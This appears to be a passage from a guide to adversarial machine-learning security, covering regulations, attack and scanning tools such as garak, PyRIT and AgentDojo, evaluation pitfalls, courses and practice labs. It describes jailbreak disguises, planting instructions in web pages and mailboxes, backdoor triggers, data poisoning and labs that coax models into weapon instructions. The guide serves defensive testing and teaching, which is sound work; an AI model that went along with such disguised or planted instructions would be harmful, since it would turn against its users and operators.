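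Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. People can disguise a request in endless ways, such as presenting it as fiction, as a professional question or as a series of innocent steps, and no finite list of rules can anticipate them all. Nobody can test every prompt either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of only ten tokens. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences and broke most of them with adaptive attacks, which also supports the argument.

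Vassilev infers that operators should keep looking for new adversarial prompts and update their guardrails to block them. The theorems don't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones. The bank's testing cycle already follows this advice, which is sound whether or not the proof supports it.

A proof that some attack exists does not show how much it would cost to find one. Suppose one filter lets through one attack in a thousand and another lets through one in a billion. If each attempt costs one cent, an attacker who tries at random would expect to spend $10 to get past the first filter and $10 million to get past the second. The same proof would apply to both filters, so a buyer needs test results to tell them apart.

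### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit legal requirements. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy or maximum attack success rate.

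The Act classes many systems as high-risk, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. Its credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 15 probably would not cover the bank's classifier, even though determined attackers target it.

The original Act applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, with final deadlines of December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers should check the amended text for the date that applies to them. Since August 2025, a separate rule, Article 55, has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.

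Technical standards give more detail about the process. ETSI, a European standards body, published a baseline for AI security, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, and one calls for security testing before release. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify that it does so. The certificate applies to the organisation's procedures and doesn't show that any particular model withstood an attack. ISO/IEC 24029-2, also from 2023, covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

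In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses, such as a single agent or a group of agents. Many security teams already work with that catalogue, so they could add tests of models to their existing routine.

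## Software tools for attack, defence and measurement

Most of the attacks and defences described so far are available as free, open-source software. An engineer can attack an image classifier or scan a chatbot without writing an attack, but still has to check that the tool works. Some well-known packages have had no release for years, and others contain mistakes. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) measured how close each attack came to the best result any attack had achieved. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one library's code and 26% with another's. A tester who used the second library would have thought the model much more robust than it was.

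### Libraries for attacking classifiers

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers the most kinds of attack. According to LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, it handles evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks on images, tables, audio and video. It also works with decision-tree libraries such as XGBoost, which makes it one of the few options for a model like the bank's fraud classifier. Its documentation lists modules for detecting poisoned data and certifying models by randomized smoothing. Development continues, but more slowly. Version 1.20.1, from July 2025, was still the latest in June 2026, when ART had about 28,000 downloads a month, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*.

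Foolbox offers only evasion attacks. It accepts a list of perturbation budgets in one call, which makes it convenient for plotting accuracy against the budget. According to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, Foolbox's latest version was more than two years old by June 2026. The developers test it with a version of PyTorch from 2021, though they expect newer ones to work.

CleverHans was one of the first attack libraries, and many older papers used it. Its last release was in July 2021, according to Snyk's *cleverhans*, so there is little reason to choose it for new work. TextAttack, from a group at the University of Virginia, attacks text classifiers. The user chooses a goal, the allowed rewordings, a search method and constraints, such as a minimum similarity in meaning to the original sentence. *BlackboxBench* (2023) collects black-box attacks on images, including attacks that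 query the target model and 30 others that are built on a substitute model and then used against the target.

The AutoAttack package runs the standard set of four attacks, and RobustBench downloads published robust models and tests them with it. AutoAttack's code last changed in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. That matters less than it would for a larger library, since a fixed benchmark should not change much. A newer attack in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* beat AutoAttack on 105 robust models in far less computation time. A team could use the newer attack for frequent checks and keep AutoAttack for comparisons with published scores.

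| Package | Maker | Licence | Works with | Latest release or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | LF AI & Data | MIT | PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn, XGBoost and others | 1.20.1, July 2025 |
| Foolbox | Rauber and colleagues | MIT | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | 3.3.4, early 2024 |
| CleverHans | CleverHans Lab | MIT | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | 4.0.0, July 2021 |
| AutoAttack | Croce and Hein | MIT | PyTorch, TensorFlow | Code changed May 2024 |
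| RobustBench | Croce and colleagues | MIT, with exceptions for some models | PyTorch | Code changed March 2025 |

### Why the same attack gives different results

Cinà and colleagues used a benchmark called AttackBench to compare 102 attacks on nine networks. Each attack is allowed the same number of forward and backward passes through the network. For each network, the benchmark plots accuracy under each attack against the maximum perturbation size, then joins the lowest points across all attacks into a single curve. An attack scores 100% if its own curve matches this one, and its score falls the further its curve lies above it.

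Small differences in code had large effects. The *AttackBench* paper (2024) found that ART restarted an attack five times by default, while the original code ran it once. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but with a fixed allowance they leave fewer steps for each run, which may explain part of the drop. The libraries also used different loss functions under the same attack name. Other problems were bugs, such as an attack that crashed unless every image was already misclassified after its first stage.

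A tester can therefore check a library's version of an attack before relying on it by running the attack's original code on the same 100 images. If the results differ on more than a few images, probably either one version has a fault or the two use different settings.

### A worked session

The session below tests an image classifier. It sets the budget, runs a weak attack and a strong one, checks for signs of gradient masking, and saves the result.

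```
SET UP
  model  = load the classifier and switch it to evaluation mode
  images = 1,000 fixed test images, pixel values from 0 to 1
  budget = 8/255, measured by L-infinity
  stop if clean accuracy differs from the known figure

ATTACK, recording the result for every image
  run FGSM
  run PGD with 40 steps
  run AutoAttack
  run Square Attack alone
  run PGD again with a budget of 1

LOOK FOR GRADIENT MASKING
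  warn if FGSM fools the model more often than PGD
  warn if Square Attack fools it more often than PGD
  warn if accuracy at a budget of 1 is well above zero

SAVE
  robust accuracy = share of images that survived every attack
                    at 8/255
  store the images, the successful attacks, all settings
  and the package versions

FOR EACH NEW VERSION OF THE MODEL
  replay the stored attacks
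  run all the attacks again from the start
  block the release if robust accuracy is below the threshold
```

Evaluation mode matters because some networks behave randomly in training mode, which weakens the attacks. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness in a model, but the warning is easy to miss. The version it then suggests uses only gradient attacks, which can fail if the gradients are masked.

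The tutorial by Croce and colleagues includes a short session that tests a model on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classified 46 correctly without an attack and 29 after PGD from Foolbox, a robust accuracy of 58%. Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack lowered this to 52%. The first fooled the model on 19 of the 46 images and the second on one more, which left 26 classified correctly.

The same model scores 59.53% under the full AutoAttack on the whole test set, so the weaker attack happened to come closer to the right figure here. With only 50 images, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. A run of this size is enough to check that the code works and to compare attacks on the same images, but it gives only a rough estimate of the model's true robust accuracy.

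Replaying the stored attacks takes seconds, so a program can do it after every change. But those attacks were made for the old parameters, so they are only transfer attacks on the new model. A new version may resist them without being more robust than the old one, so the session also reruns every attack against the new model.

### Packages for proofs and privacy

auto_LiRPA calculates bounds on what a PyTorch network can output when its input varies within a budget. It offers both kinds of bound from the earlier two-neuron example. α,β-CROWN, built on it by the same team, adds the splitting into cases that completed the proof. For each problem it returns a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. Both have the permissive BSD licence, and the team still develops α,β-CROWN, which won the July 2026 verification competition.

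Opacus, an Apache-licensed library from Meta, adds differential privacy to PyTorch training. The engineer gives it the model, optimiser, data loader, clipping length and noise level, and it tracks ε during training. The method needs a separate gradient for each example, so Opacus rejects networks that use batch normalisation, a common component that mixes information between the examples in a batch. Its default random-number generator is fast but not cryptographically secure, so a release that depends on the privacy guarantee needs the slower secure mode.

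Privacy Meter, from Reza Shokri's group at the National University of Singapore, audits models for membership inference. It trains comparison models and reports how many training records an attack identifies at a low false-positive rate. ART also includes membership attacks, but the simplest one assumes that every record the model classifies correctly was in the training data. If the model is right on 90% of new records, that attack wrongly flags 90% of them. The attack can reveal overfitting but can't show that any particular person is exposed.

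### Checking model files

ModelScan, an Apache-licensed scanner from the security company Protect AI, reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and reports calls to dangerous functions. It also checks some Keras and TensorFlow formats. A scanner like this recognises only the formats and functions its developers thought of. The attackers who hid malware in GGUF files in November 2026 used a chat template, which a pickle scanner would not normally inspect.

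The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so verification fails if a configuration file or template is later changed. The person checking has to state whose signature they expect, because otherwise an attacker's own valid signature would pass.

Attackers can exploit testing tools too. NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in every version of ART up to 1.20.1. The component that runs ART on Kubeflow, a system for machine-learning pipelines, loads model files without the setting that stops pickle from running code. An attacker who can replace the model file can therefore take over the machine running the test. Engineers should open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine with no passwords or keys on it, even just to test them.

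### Scanners and search frameworks for language models

Tools for testing language models either replay prompts from a fixed collection or use another model to write new ones during the test. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared garak and PyRIT with two other tools on four models of the time. Tools that mostly replayed fixed prompts reported the highest attack success rates. They have probably lost that advantage on the leading models, because Franco (2026) found that fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked on two of them.

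garak, from NVIDIA, began mainly as a scanner of the first kind. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes in version 0.18.0, the current release in early December 2026, and some of them now adapt to the model's answers. It has the Apache licence and runs on Linux, macOS and Windows.

PyRIT is better suited to searching for new attacks. In its multi-turn attacks, one model writes a message, the target replies, and a second model judges whether the attack has succeeded or should continue. Microsoft's *PyRIT* now also offers a command-line scanner and a graphical interface for human testers, and it can test whole applications through a web browser. It is developing quickly. According to a consultancy's overview, also titled *PyRIT*, version 1.0.0 came out under the MIT licence in July 2026 and included techniques taken from garak. By early December, the current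 version was 1.2.1. PyRIT and garak now overlap, so knowing which kind of attack a test used is more useful than knowing which tool ran it.

Neither tool comes with a complete test for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) tried PyRIT on threats such as poisoned memory and misuse of tools, and analysed the gaps. Microsoft (2025) sells a managed service built on PyRIT that covers agents.

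AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, provides ready-made tasks, tools and planted instructions. Its fixed attacks are now weak, but a tester can replace them, as Nasr and colleagues did with their search attack. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, is a general framework for writing tests. To test the email assistant in Inspect, an engineer would supply the agent, a set of mailboxes with planted messages, and a scoring program that checks what mail the agent sent. Both tools have the MIT licence, and OpenAI cites both in its paper on GPT-Red.

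HarmBench, published in 2024 by the Center for AI Safety and others, also has the MIT licence. It includes 510 requests that models should refuse, code for several attacks, and a model that judges the answers. Developers have had two years to train on those requests, so a low attack success rate on them is weak evidence that a model would resist attacks using new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI now report results on the Gray Swan prompt injection attacks.

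Newer search frameworks include *OpenRT* (2026), which tests models that accept images as well as text. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes another, which engineers can install as part of the dreadnode Python package. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends giving every search the same query budget. Otherwise, a developer can't tell whether a new version of a model resists attacks better or faced fewer attempts.

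### A garak run from probes to report

1. The engineer chooses a target, which can be a bare model or a complete application reached through its web address.
2. The engineer chooses the probes. One setting selects all those that NVIDIA has tagged with OWASP's first risk, prompt injection. By default, garak runs every active probe and leaves out the inactive ones.
3. garak sends each prompt to the target five times. Optional "buffs" first translate, paraphrase or encode the prompt.
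4. A detector checks each answer for the failure that the probe was meant to cause.
5. garak prints a score for each probe, such as 840/840, the number of acceptable answers out of the total.
6. It writes a full record of the run and a separate log of the successful attacks. Safety CLI notes that it also produces a web page summarising the results.

A score of 840/840 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe used only 168 different prompts, with five answers to each. By the earlier rule, 840 independent failed attacks would put the true attack success rate below about 0.4%. If the model responds to each prompt in much the same way every time, the limit is closer to 1.8%. Either figure applies only to prompts like those in the probe. AppSec Santa reports that garak gained confidence intervals in version 0.14.1, but these also apply only to such prompts.

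The detector can also be wrong. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand and found that garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37%. They tested a version from 2024 that mostly looked for particular strings of text, so the current rate may be lower. An engineer can check the detector by reading a random sample of the answers that passed.

A faulty connection can also produce a clean report. garak includes a dummy target that always returns empty text, and that target fails only the probes that require an answer. An application that returns nothing because its access key has expired would look just as safe. If the engineer connected garak to the model alone, the report doesn't cover the mailbox, tools or permissions of the assistant built on it.

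### Common errors

Wrong input scaling is easy to miss because the program still runs. Many classifiers take standardised inputs, which are pixel values minus their mean, divided by their standard deviation (about 0.25 on CIFAR-10). If the tester applies a budget of 8/255 to the standardised values, the original pixels can change by only about 2/255, and the model looks far more robust than it is. Standardisation should be the first step inside the model, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values.

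Preparing the images wrongly can have a similar effect. RobustBench once resized and cropped a set of corrupted ImageNet pictures that were already the right size. Correcting this in 2022 swapped the top two models on that leaderboard.

An attack's default settings may use too few steps. Foolbox's PGD takes 40 steps by default, each one-thirtieth of the budget, so a pixel can move at most 1.33 times the budget. After a random start, it may need to move up to twice the budget to reach the best value. Testers can fix this by doubling the number of steps until the result stops changing.

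Defaults also change between versions. According to NVIDIA, garak collected ten answers per prompt by default in December 2024, but it now collects five. A prompt that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries and a 41% chance in five. Upgrading garak could therefore make an unchanged model seem safer, so the engineer should record the number of answers per prompt along with the garak version.

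Stale prompt sets cause the same kind of false confidence. A team that has used one collection for a year may have trained its model on those prompts, and so may the developer of the underlying model. The team should therefore report results on old prompts and fresh attacks separately.

### Tools for each threat model

| Attacker | Tool to start with | Stronger test or further protection |
|---|---|---|
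| Has full access to an image classifier | AutoAttack, through RobustBench | An adaptive attack written for the defence |
| Can only query an image classifier | Square Attack | Other attacks from BlackboxBench |
| Controls some fields of a card payment | Black-box attacks in ART | A search limited to payments that a thief could make |
| Rewords messages to get past a text filter | TextAttack | People who know the spammers' methods |
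| Can make any change within a budget to a small network's input | auto_LiRPA | α,β-CROWN |
| Wants to know whether a record was in the training data | Privacy Meter | Canaries, and training with Opacus |
| Has poisoned some training data | Poison detectors in ART | Hashes and records of where the data came from |
| Publishes a malicious model file | ModelScan | Signature checks and an isolated machine |
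| Asks a chatbot for forbidden material | garak | Multi-turn attacks in PyRIT, and human testers |
| Sends messages to someone else's agent | AgentDojo | Scenarios written in Inspect, with an attacker that adapts |

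## Courses, books, papers and practice exercises

An engineer can learn to run most of these tools in a few days, but learning when to distrust their results takes longer. Researchers have hardly studied which courses or exercises teach this best. A learner can at least order the material so that each step requires only the earlier ones.

### Free university courses

Two free courses cover the mathematics of attacks on classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness* (Mądry and Kolter) is a tutorial from the 2018 NeurIPS conference, with slides and a website. Zhang (2020) based a talk on the website, covering its chapters on linear models, adversarial examples and adversarial training in that order. Starting with linear models helps because the reader can calculate the worst attack exactly and so catch mistakes in the code. The tutorial is older than AutoAttack and has nothing useful on chatbots. It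 also emphasises formal verification (NeurIPS, *Adversarial Robustness*), and verification software has improved greatly since 2018.

Battista Biggio, who was among the first to attack classifiers with gradients, teaches the other course, *Machine Learning Security*, at the University of Cagliari. The 2024 slides cover threat models, evasion, poisoning, privacy and Windows malware, and the university also lists a guest lecture on certified defences. None of the lectures is mainly about language models. The university's *Master's Degree in Computer Engineering, Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* includes the course as an option for 2026/27.

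Many other universities publish a schedule and reading list, which can be enough for someone studying alone. Northeastern University's *CY 4100*, from autumn 2025, is a good model for beginners. Its first reading is S. Keshav's "How to Read a Paper", which recommends skimming a paper, then reading it without the proofs, then trying to reconstruct it. The NIST taxonomy comes next, before any research on attacks. A project counts for half the grade.

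Columbia University's *COMS 4995* (2026) gives more attention to language models, including prompt injection, policy enforcement and secure designs. Swarthmore College's autumn 2026 course, one of the newest, has labs on attack and defence, followed by a project that students complete in stages. Vakanski's *CS 487/587 Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) links to older material on adversarial examples from four years of teaching at the University of Idaho.

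University course exercises are often unavailable to people outside the university. National Taiwan University's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2025) has students write attacks and defences, but the slides and homework are on the university's internal system. The public schedule still shows which papers to read before attempting similar exercises.

### Company training and certificates

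NVIDIA sells an online course called *Exploring Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which learners build some of their own attacks. NVIDIA (2026) still listed it in its May catalogue, at $90 with a certificate. The security blogger reworr rated it the best of six options in *Overview of AI Security Courses*, an undated comparison. The course had more than ten interactive notebooks on evasion, model extraction, poisoning and language models. NVIDIA says it takes eight hours, but reworr allowed about two weeks, so 20 hours is a safer guess for someone who does all the exercises.

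Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101*, a series of ten videos from July 2025, explains how generative models work, then covers direct and indirect prompt injection, attacks that take one or several messages, defences, and automation with PyRIT. It requires little mathematics. It doesn't cover attacks on classifiers, and parts of it are dated. The defence episode presents spotlighting, which hardly slowed the search attack by Nasr and colleagues on one model. The PyRIT episodes predate version 1.0 of the tool.

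| Course | Level | Time | Cost | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and Kolter | Calculus, linear algebra, some PyTorch | About 15 hours | Free | 2018 |
| University of Cagliari | Master's students | 50 class hours | Slides free | On the 2026/27 degree plan |
| NVIDIA | Some Python and machine learning | 8 to 20 hours | $90 | In the May 2026 catalogue |
| Microsoft | Beginners | Ten videos, plus labs | Videos free | July 2025 |

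Practical certificates vary a lot in price and content. The Certified AI/ML Pentester exam cost £250 when reworr took it. Despite its name, it covered only prompt injection, and reworr advised playing Gandalf instead, a free game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. The security company HiddenLayer runs a two-day course, *Advanced Adversarial Machine Learning Training*, that covers both attacks and defences. Graduate School USA's *AI Red Teaming and Assurance Course* costs $1,049 for 12 hours, or about $87 an hour, compared with $11 an hour for NVIDIA's course. It is meant for US federal staff who have to show that a system can be trusted.

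A certificate may be worth having if an employer asks for one. It is weak evidence of skill, because an exam lasting a few hours can't test whether someone would notice that an attack had failed for the wrong reason. A public write-up of a finished project would be better evidence.

### Books and surveys

The three standard books all appeared before ChatGPT:

- *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar, 2018) comes from the Berkeley group behind "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?". It is strongest on theory and on older systems, with long case studies of poisoning a spam filter and a network monitor. The University of Genoa still recommends it in a 2025/26 course, together with the history by Biggio and Roli.
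- *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vorobeychik and Kantarcioglu, 2018) is shorter and treats attacks and defences as optimisation problems. It suits a reader who wants one notation for evasion and poisoning. Its chapter on deep learning is the most dated part.
- *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning* (Chen and Hsieh, 2022) covers attacks, verification and defences for neural networks. *IST 597* (2026), a graduate seminar, recommends it. Of the three, it is the best match for current work on image classifiers.

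These are commercial books, and most readers will need only one of them. *Winning the Battle for Secure ML* (Maaroof, 2025) is an easier textbook that is free to read online and has learning outcomes for each chapter. *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies* (Sotiropoulos, 2024) is a practical book for engineers that also covers language models. For attacks on agents, readers still need recent papers and the AI companies' system cards.

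A survey is more useful as an index than as a first introduction. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, May 2026) began with 437 possible sources and ended with 253 references. The last search for new sources was in March 2026. The survey sorts attacks and defences by stage of development and has case studies on cars, medicine, finance, language and connected devices. It also links the research to standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which will help readers who have to write a company policy.

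Tekeste and colleagues acknowledge that research on images and text largely shaped their categories, so a reader working on tabular data will find less that applies. Like any survey of its size, theirs covers only a small part of the thousands of papers on the subject. Its comparison tables have notes where studies used different measures, but a reader should still check the threat models in the original papers before comparing two numbers.

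### Twelve papers in reading order

Carlini (2018) wrote the best-known reading list for beginners. It groups papers by what the reader must already know. For example, it puts detectors after attacks and transferability, because readers can't judge a detector without knowing how an attacker would get past it. The list covers only evasion, and Carlini last updated it in November 2019. *AML reading notes* is a practitioner's companion to a reading list that starts with the same paper as Carlini's. It discusses which habits from ordinary information security also apply to adversarial machine learning.

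The list below keeps Carlini's approach and adds later work and other kinds of attack. The first five papers explain the standard attack and defence, which readers need to understand before the sixth and seventh. The next three can be read in any order.

1. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio and colleagues, 2013). The models are small, and the paper states clearly what the attacker can change.
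2. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013). Read it for the experiments, since later work has mostly replaced its explanation.
3. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014). It introduces FGSM, which takes a few lines of code.
4. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). It compares several loss functions and shows how much the choice matters.
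5. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry and colleagues, 2017). This is the source for PGD and multi-step adversarial training.
6. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye and colleagues, 2018). It teaches the reader to ask why an attack failed.
7. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020). Read the description of each of the 13 defences, stop, and guess its weakness before going on.
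8. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen and colleagues, 2019). The main proof is short enough to work through in an afternoon.
9. *BadNets* (Gu and colleagues, 2017). The digit experiment is easy to repeat on a laptop.
10. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It is also a lesson in how an average can hide the people most at risk.
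11. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025). It applies the method of the seventh paper to language models.
12. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando and colleagues, 2026). Anyone choosing a research topic should read it before settling on a vague one.

A careful first reading takes about five hours per paper, though the first three are quicker. A security engineer who wants fewer papers could start with *Five essential machine learning security papers*, a list from the security company Fox-IT. One paper on the list describes a backdoor in a face-recognition system that is triggered by a particular pair of reading glasses.

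The University of Cagliari's reading-group list of 11 papers covers classifiers in more depth. It overlaps with these 12 but adds model extraction and poisoning with correctly labeled examples. It also includes a 2021 paper on discovering adaptive attacks automatically. That paper is interesting to read beside the seventh paper here, in which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that adaptive attacks couldn't be automated.

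### Conferences and new work

The most specialised conference is SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. Other important work appears at the security conferences IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS, and at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. AISec is a long-running workshop on the subject. Following one of these isn't enough, because even one researcher's papers can be spread across several. For example, dblp, a free index of computer-science publications, lists 2024 papers by Nicholas Carlini at SaTML, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NeurIPS.

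Conferences are also slow: the study of poisoning web-scale data sets came out in 2023 but didn't appear at IEEE S&P until 2024. A reader can get results sooner by checking the preprints of a dozen active researchers once a month. System cards are often the only source for tests of commercial models. The RobustBench leaderboard shows when a better attack has lowered an old score.

A group can cover more papers by dividing the reading. In a 2026 seminar at George Mason University, every student picks a different paper each week and describes it to the class in five minutes. A company team of six could do the same over a weekly lunch and cover about 300 papers a year.

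### Practice challenges and contests

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player attacks a deliberately weak system and receives a hidden string, the flag, if the attack works. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* has 12 such challenges for language models: six easy, four medium and two hard. Most goals recur at a higher difficulty. For example, players have to plant instructions in a mock web page at all three levels. Microsoft staff wrote the labs for a course at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, and anyone can run them.

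The labs require Docker (a program for running packaged software) and an Azure OpenAI account, where usage costs money. The setup instructions give gpt-4o as the example model, so an attack that succeeds in the labs may not work on a current model. In four of the challenges, the learner has to get the model to give instructions for making a weapon. A learner can practise the same multi-turn attack in another lab, where the aim is only to make the model swear about inflation.

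PortSwigger, a web-security company, has free labs on language models connected to web applications. They take about two hours, but reworr found them unrealistic.

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Vishruti Kakkad and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied whether such challenges can teach data poisoning. They gave 15 students two challenges about a fictional bakery, with 15 minutes for each. In the first, a classifier retrained on every sentence the player typed, and the player had to raise its confidence to 80% on six test sentences. In the second, the player had to feed misleading messages to an ordering chatbot until it mistook one kind of cookie for another product. Twelve students solved the first challenge and none solved the second, although eight of the 15 thought they had enough time.

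Afterwards, more students agreed that such challenges are a good way to learn about machine learning, and more saw a connection between machine learning and security. They were slightly less enthusiastic than before about challenges for learning security in general. But the researchers didn't test what the students had learned and had no comparison group that studied another way. The students had volunteered in response to a poster for "security or CTF enthusiasts". The study therefore can't show that the challenges teach poisoning better than a lecture would.

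Fifteen people are also too few to estimate success rates precisely. Even if they had been a random sample of students, the true rate, at 95% confidence, could be from about 52% to 96% on the first challenge and as high as 18% on the second.

Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals, recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for Carnegie Mellon alumni. Seven said they kept up with security threats to machine learning, and social media was the most popular source. None mentioned capture-the-flag challenges, but with a sample this small, up to 22% of professionals could plausibly use them.

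The survey's main statistical finding, that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, is weaker still. The researchers measured concern with a question that, as printed in the appendix, asks only whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem". They also ran six tests and called three significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Dividing that threshold by six, a common correction for multiple tests, would leave only one. Some percentages are also impossible, such as the 95% of 12 participants who had worked with machine-learning algorithms. The survey is a reasonable source of questions for a larger study, but it provides almost no evidence about the industry.

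The students' results suggest that the second challenge was too big a step up from the first. A learner could fill the gap by programming the toy spam filter described earlier and poisoning it with the word "quokka". The exercise takes about an hour, and the learner can compare the number of poisoned messages needed with the earlier figure.

Public red-teaming contests, like the one Nasr and colleagues used, offer live targets, permission to attack them and a judge. In a 2024 SaTML contest, teams built defences for a language model and then attacked each other's, which is good practice for both skills. Contests open and close within weeks, so learners have to look for current ones. The permission covers only the systems and methods named in the rules. Trying the same attack on a company's live product may break its terms of service or the law.

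### Four projects

The projects are ordered from easiest to hardest, and each has a result the learner can check. The software is free and is described in the previous section.

**1. Write a threat model (about 4 hours).** Choose a system you know well and describe one attacker in two pages: the goal, knowledge, abilities, number of attempts and what counts as success. Then list ten possible attacks and mark each as in or out of scope. Ask a colleague to do the same, using only the two pages. The threat model is finished when you both agree on all ten. The first version will probably fail because it leaves out what the attacker can't do.

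**2. Implement PGD (about 12 hours).** Write the attack without a library and test it first on the three-input linear model from earlier. It should lower the example input's score to −0.3 with an L∞ budget of 0.1, and to about −0.07 with an L2 budget of 0.1. Then attack an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255, where accuracy should fall to almost zero. Compare the attack with a library's version on 1,000 images, using the same settings. The results should differ by less than one percentage point. *Projet IA* (Vérine and Delattre, 2025), from a course at Université Paris Dauphine, gave students a similar amount of time for a project on adversarial examples, with three sessions of about three and a half hours each.

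**3. Reproducing a benchmark result (about 12 hours, plus computing time).** This exercise involves downloading a model from RobustBench and running AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. The result should be within about three percentage points of the published figure. On all 10,000 images it should be within a few tenths of a point, because the only remaining source of variation is the randomness in the attacks. If the difference is larger, the things to check are the pixel scaling, evaluation mode and package versions, and finding the cause teaches more than getting the right number the first time.

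**4. Breaking a published defence in a local copy (about 60 hours).** The learner should start with a defence that someone else has already broken, so that there is a known answer, but shouldn't read how they did it. The k-winners-take-all network is a good choice because AutoAttack, the standard tool, still left one such network with 18.5% robust accuracy, so a learner who gets well below that has outperformed it. The project also needs a written explanation of why the original attack failed.

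The next exercise is to try to break a recent defence that has public code. This has a good chance of working, because, as Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019, most papers that propose defences are "quickly shown to be incorrect". Before announcing a result, it is worth using their checklist and sending the result to the defence's developers, since a bug in the copy can make a defence look broken.

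People who work on agents can do a shorter version in about 25 hours. They run an open-weight model on their own machine in AgentDojo, add the spotlighting defence, and write an attack that revises its text after each failure. They then report the share of test cases broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with and without spotlighting. The goal is to beat AgentDojo's fixed attack and explain how the revised texts differed from it.

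### A path for a machine-learning engineer

This path takes about 80 hours and is for engineers who can already train a neural network in PyTorch. They usually know how to measure average accuracy but have little practice in thinking about an attacker, so the path starts with the threat model.

1. The opening chapters of the NIST taxonomy, then project 1 (8 hours).
2. The tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, running all the code (15 hours).
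3. Project 2, while the mathematics is fresh (12 hours).
4. Papers 5 to 7 (12 hours). They make more sense to someone who has already seen an attack fail because of a bug.
5. Project 3 (12 hours). This is the closest to a routine test at work.
6. Biggio's slides on poisoning and privacy (8 hours).
7. Microsoft's videos and a few of its labs (13 hours). An engineer whose product is built on a language model should move this step up to second place.

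### A path for a security engineer

This path takes about 140 hours and assumes you know Python and have experience with ordinary security testing, but not with machine learning. When NVIDIA (2023) taught a two-day course at Black Hat, most of the security professionals attending were just starting to work with machine learning, so the instructors began with the basics of NumPy, a Python library for arrays of numbers.

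1. Microsoft's videos and the six easy labs, leaving out any that ask for weapon instructions (15 hours). Attacks written in plain language make use of skills that the engineer already has.
2. An introductory machine-learning course (60 hours). Biggio teaches one too, and the slides for the University of Cagliari's *Machine Learning* (2026) lead naturally to those on security.
3. NVIDIA's course (20 hours), which covers the main kinds of attack with ready-made code.
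4. Project 1, for a system at work (5 hours). It comes later than in the first path because the engineer can already write threat models but needs to know what control of the training data would give an attacker.
5. Project 2 (15 hours). It takes a little longer for someone new to gradients.
6. The agent version of project 4 (25 hours).

Someone who tests only chatbots and agents can postpone steps 2, 3 and 5, which leaves about 45 hours. That is enough to run useful tests, but not to judge a company's claims about a classifier.

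### A path for a future researcher

A researcher needs linear algebra, probability and calculus, plus one course in machine learning and one in security. The University of Illinois' *CS 562*, a graduate course offered in autumn 2026, requires both courses. The path takes about 200 hours before any original work.

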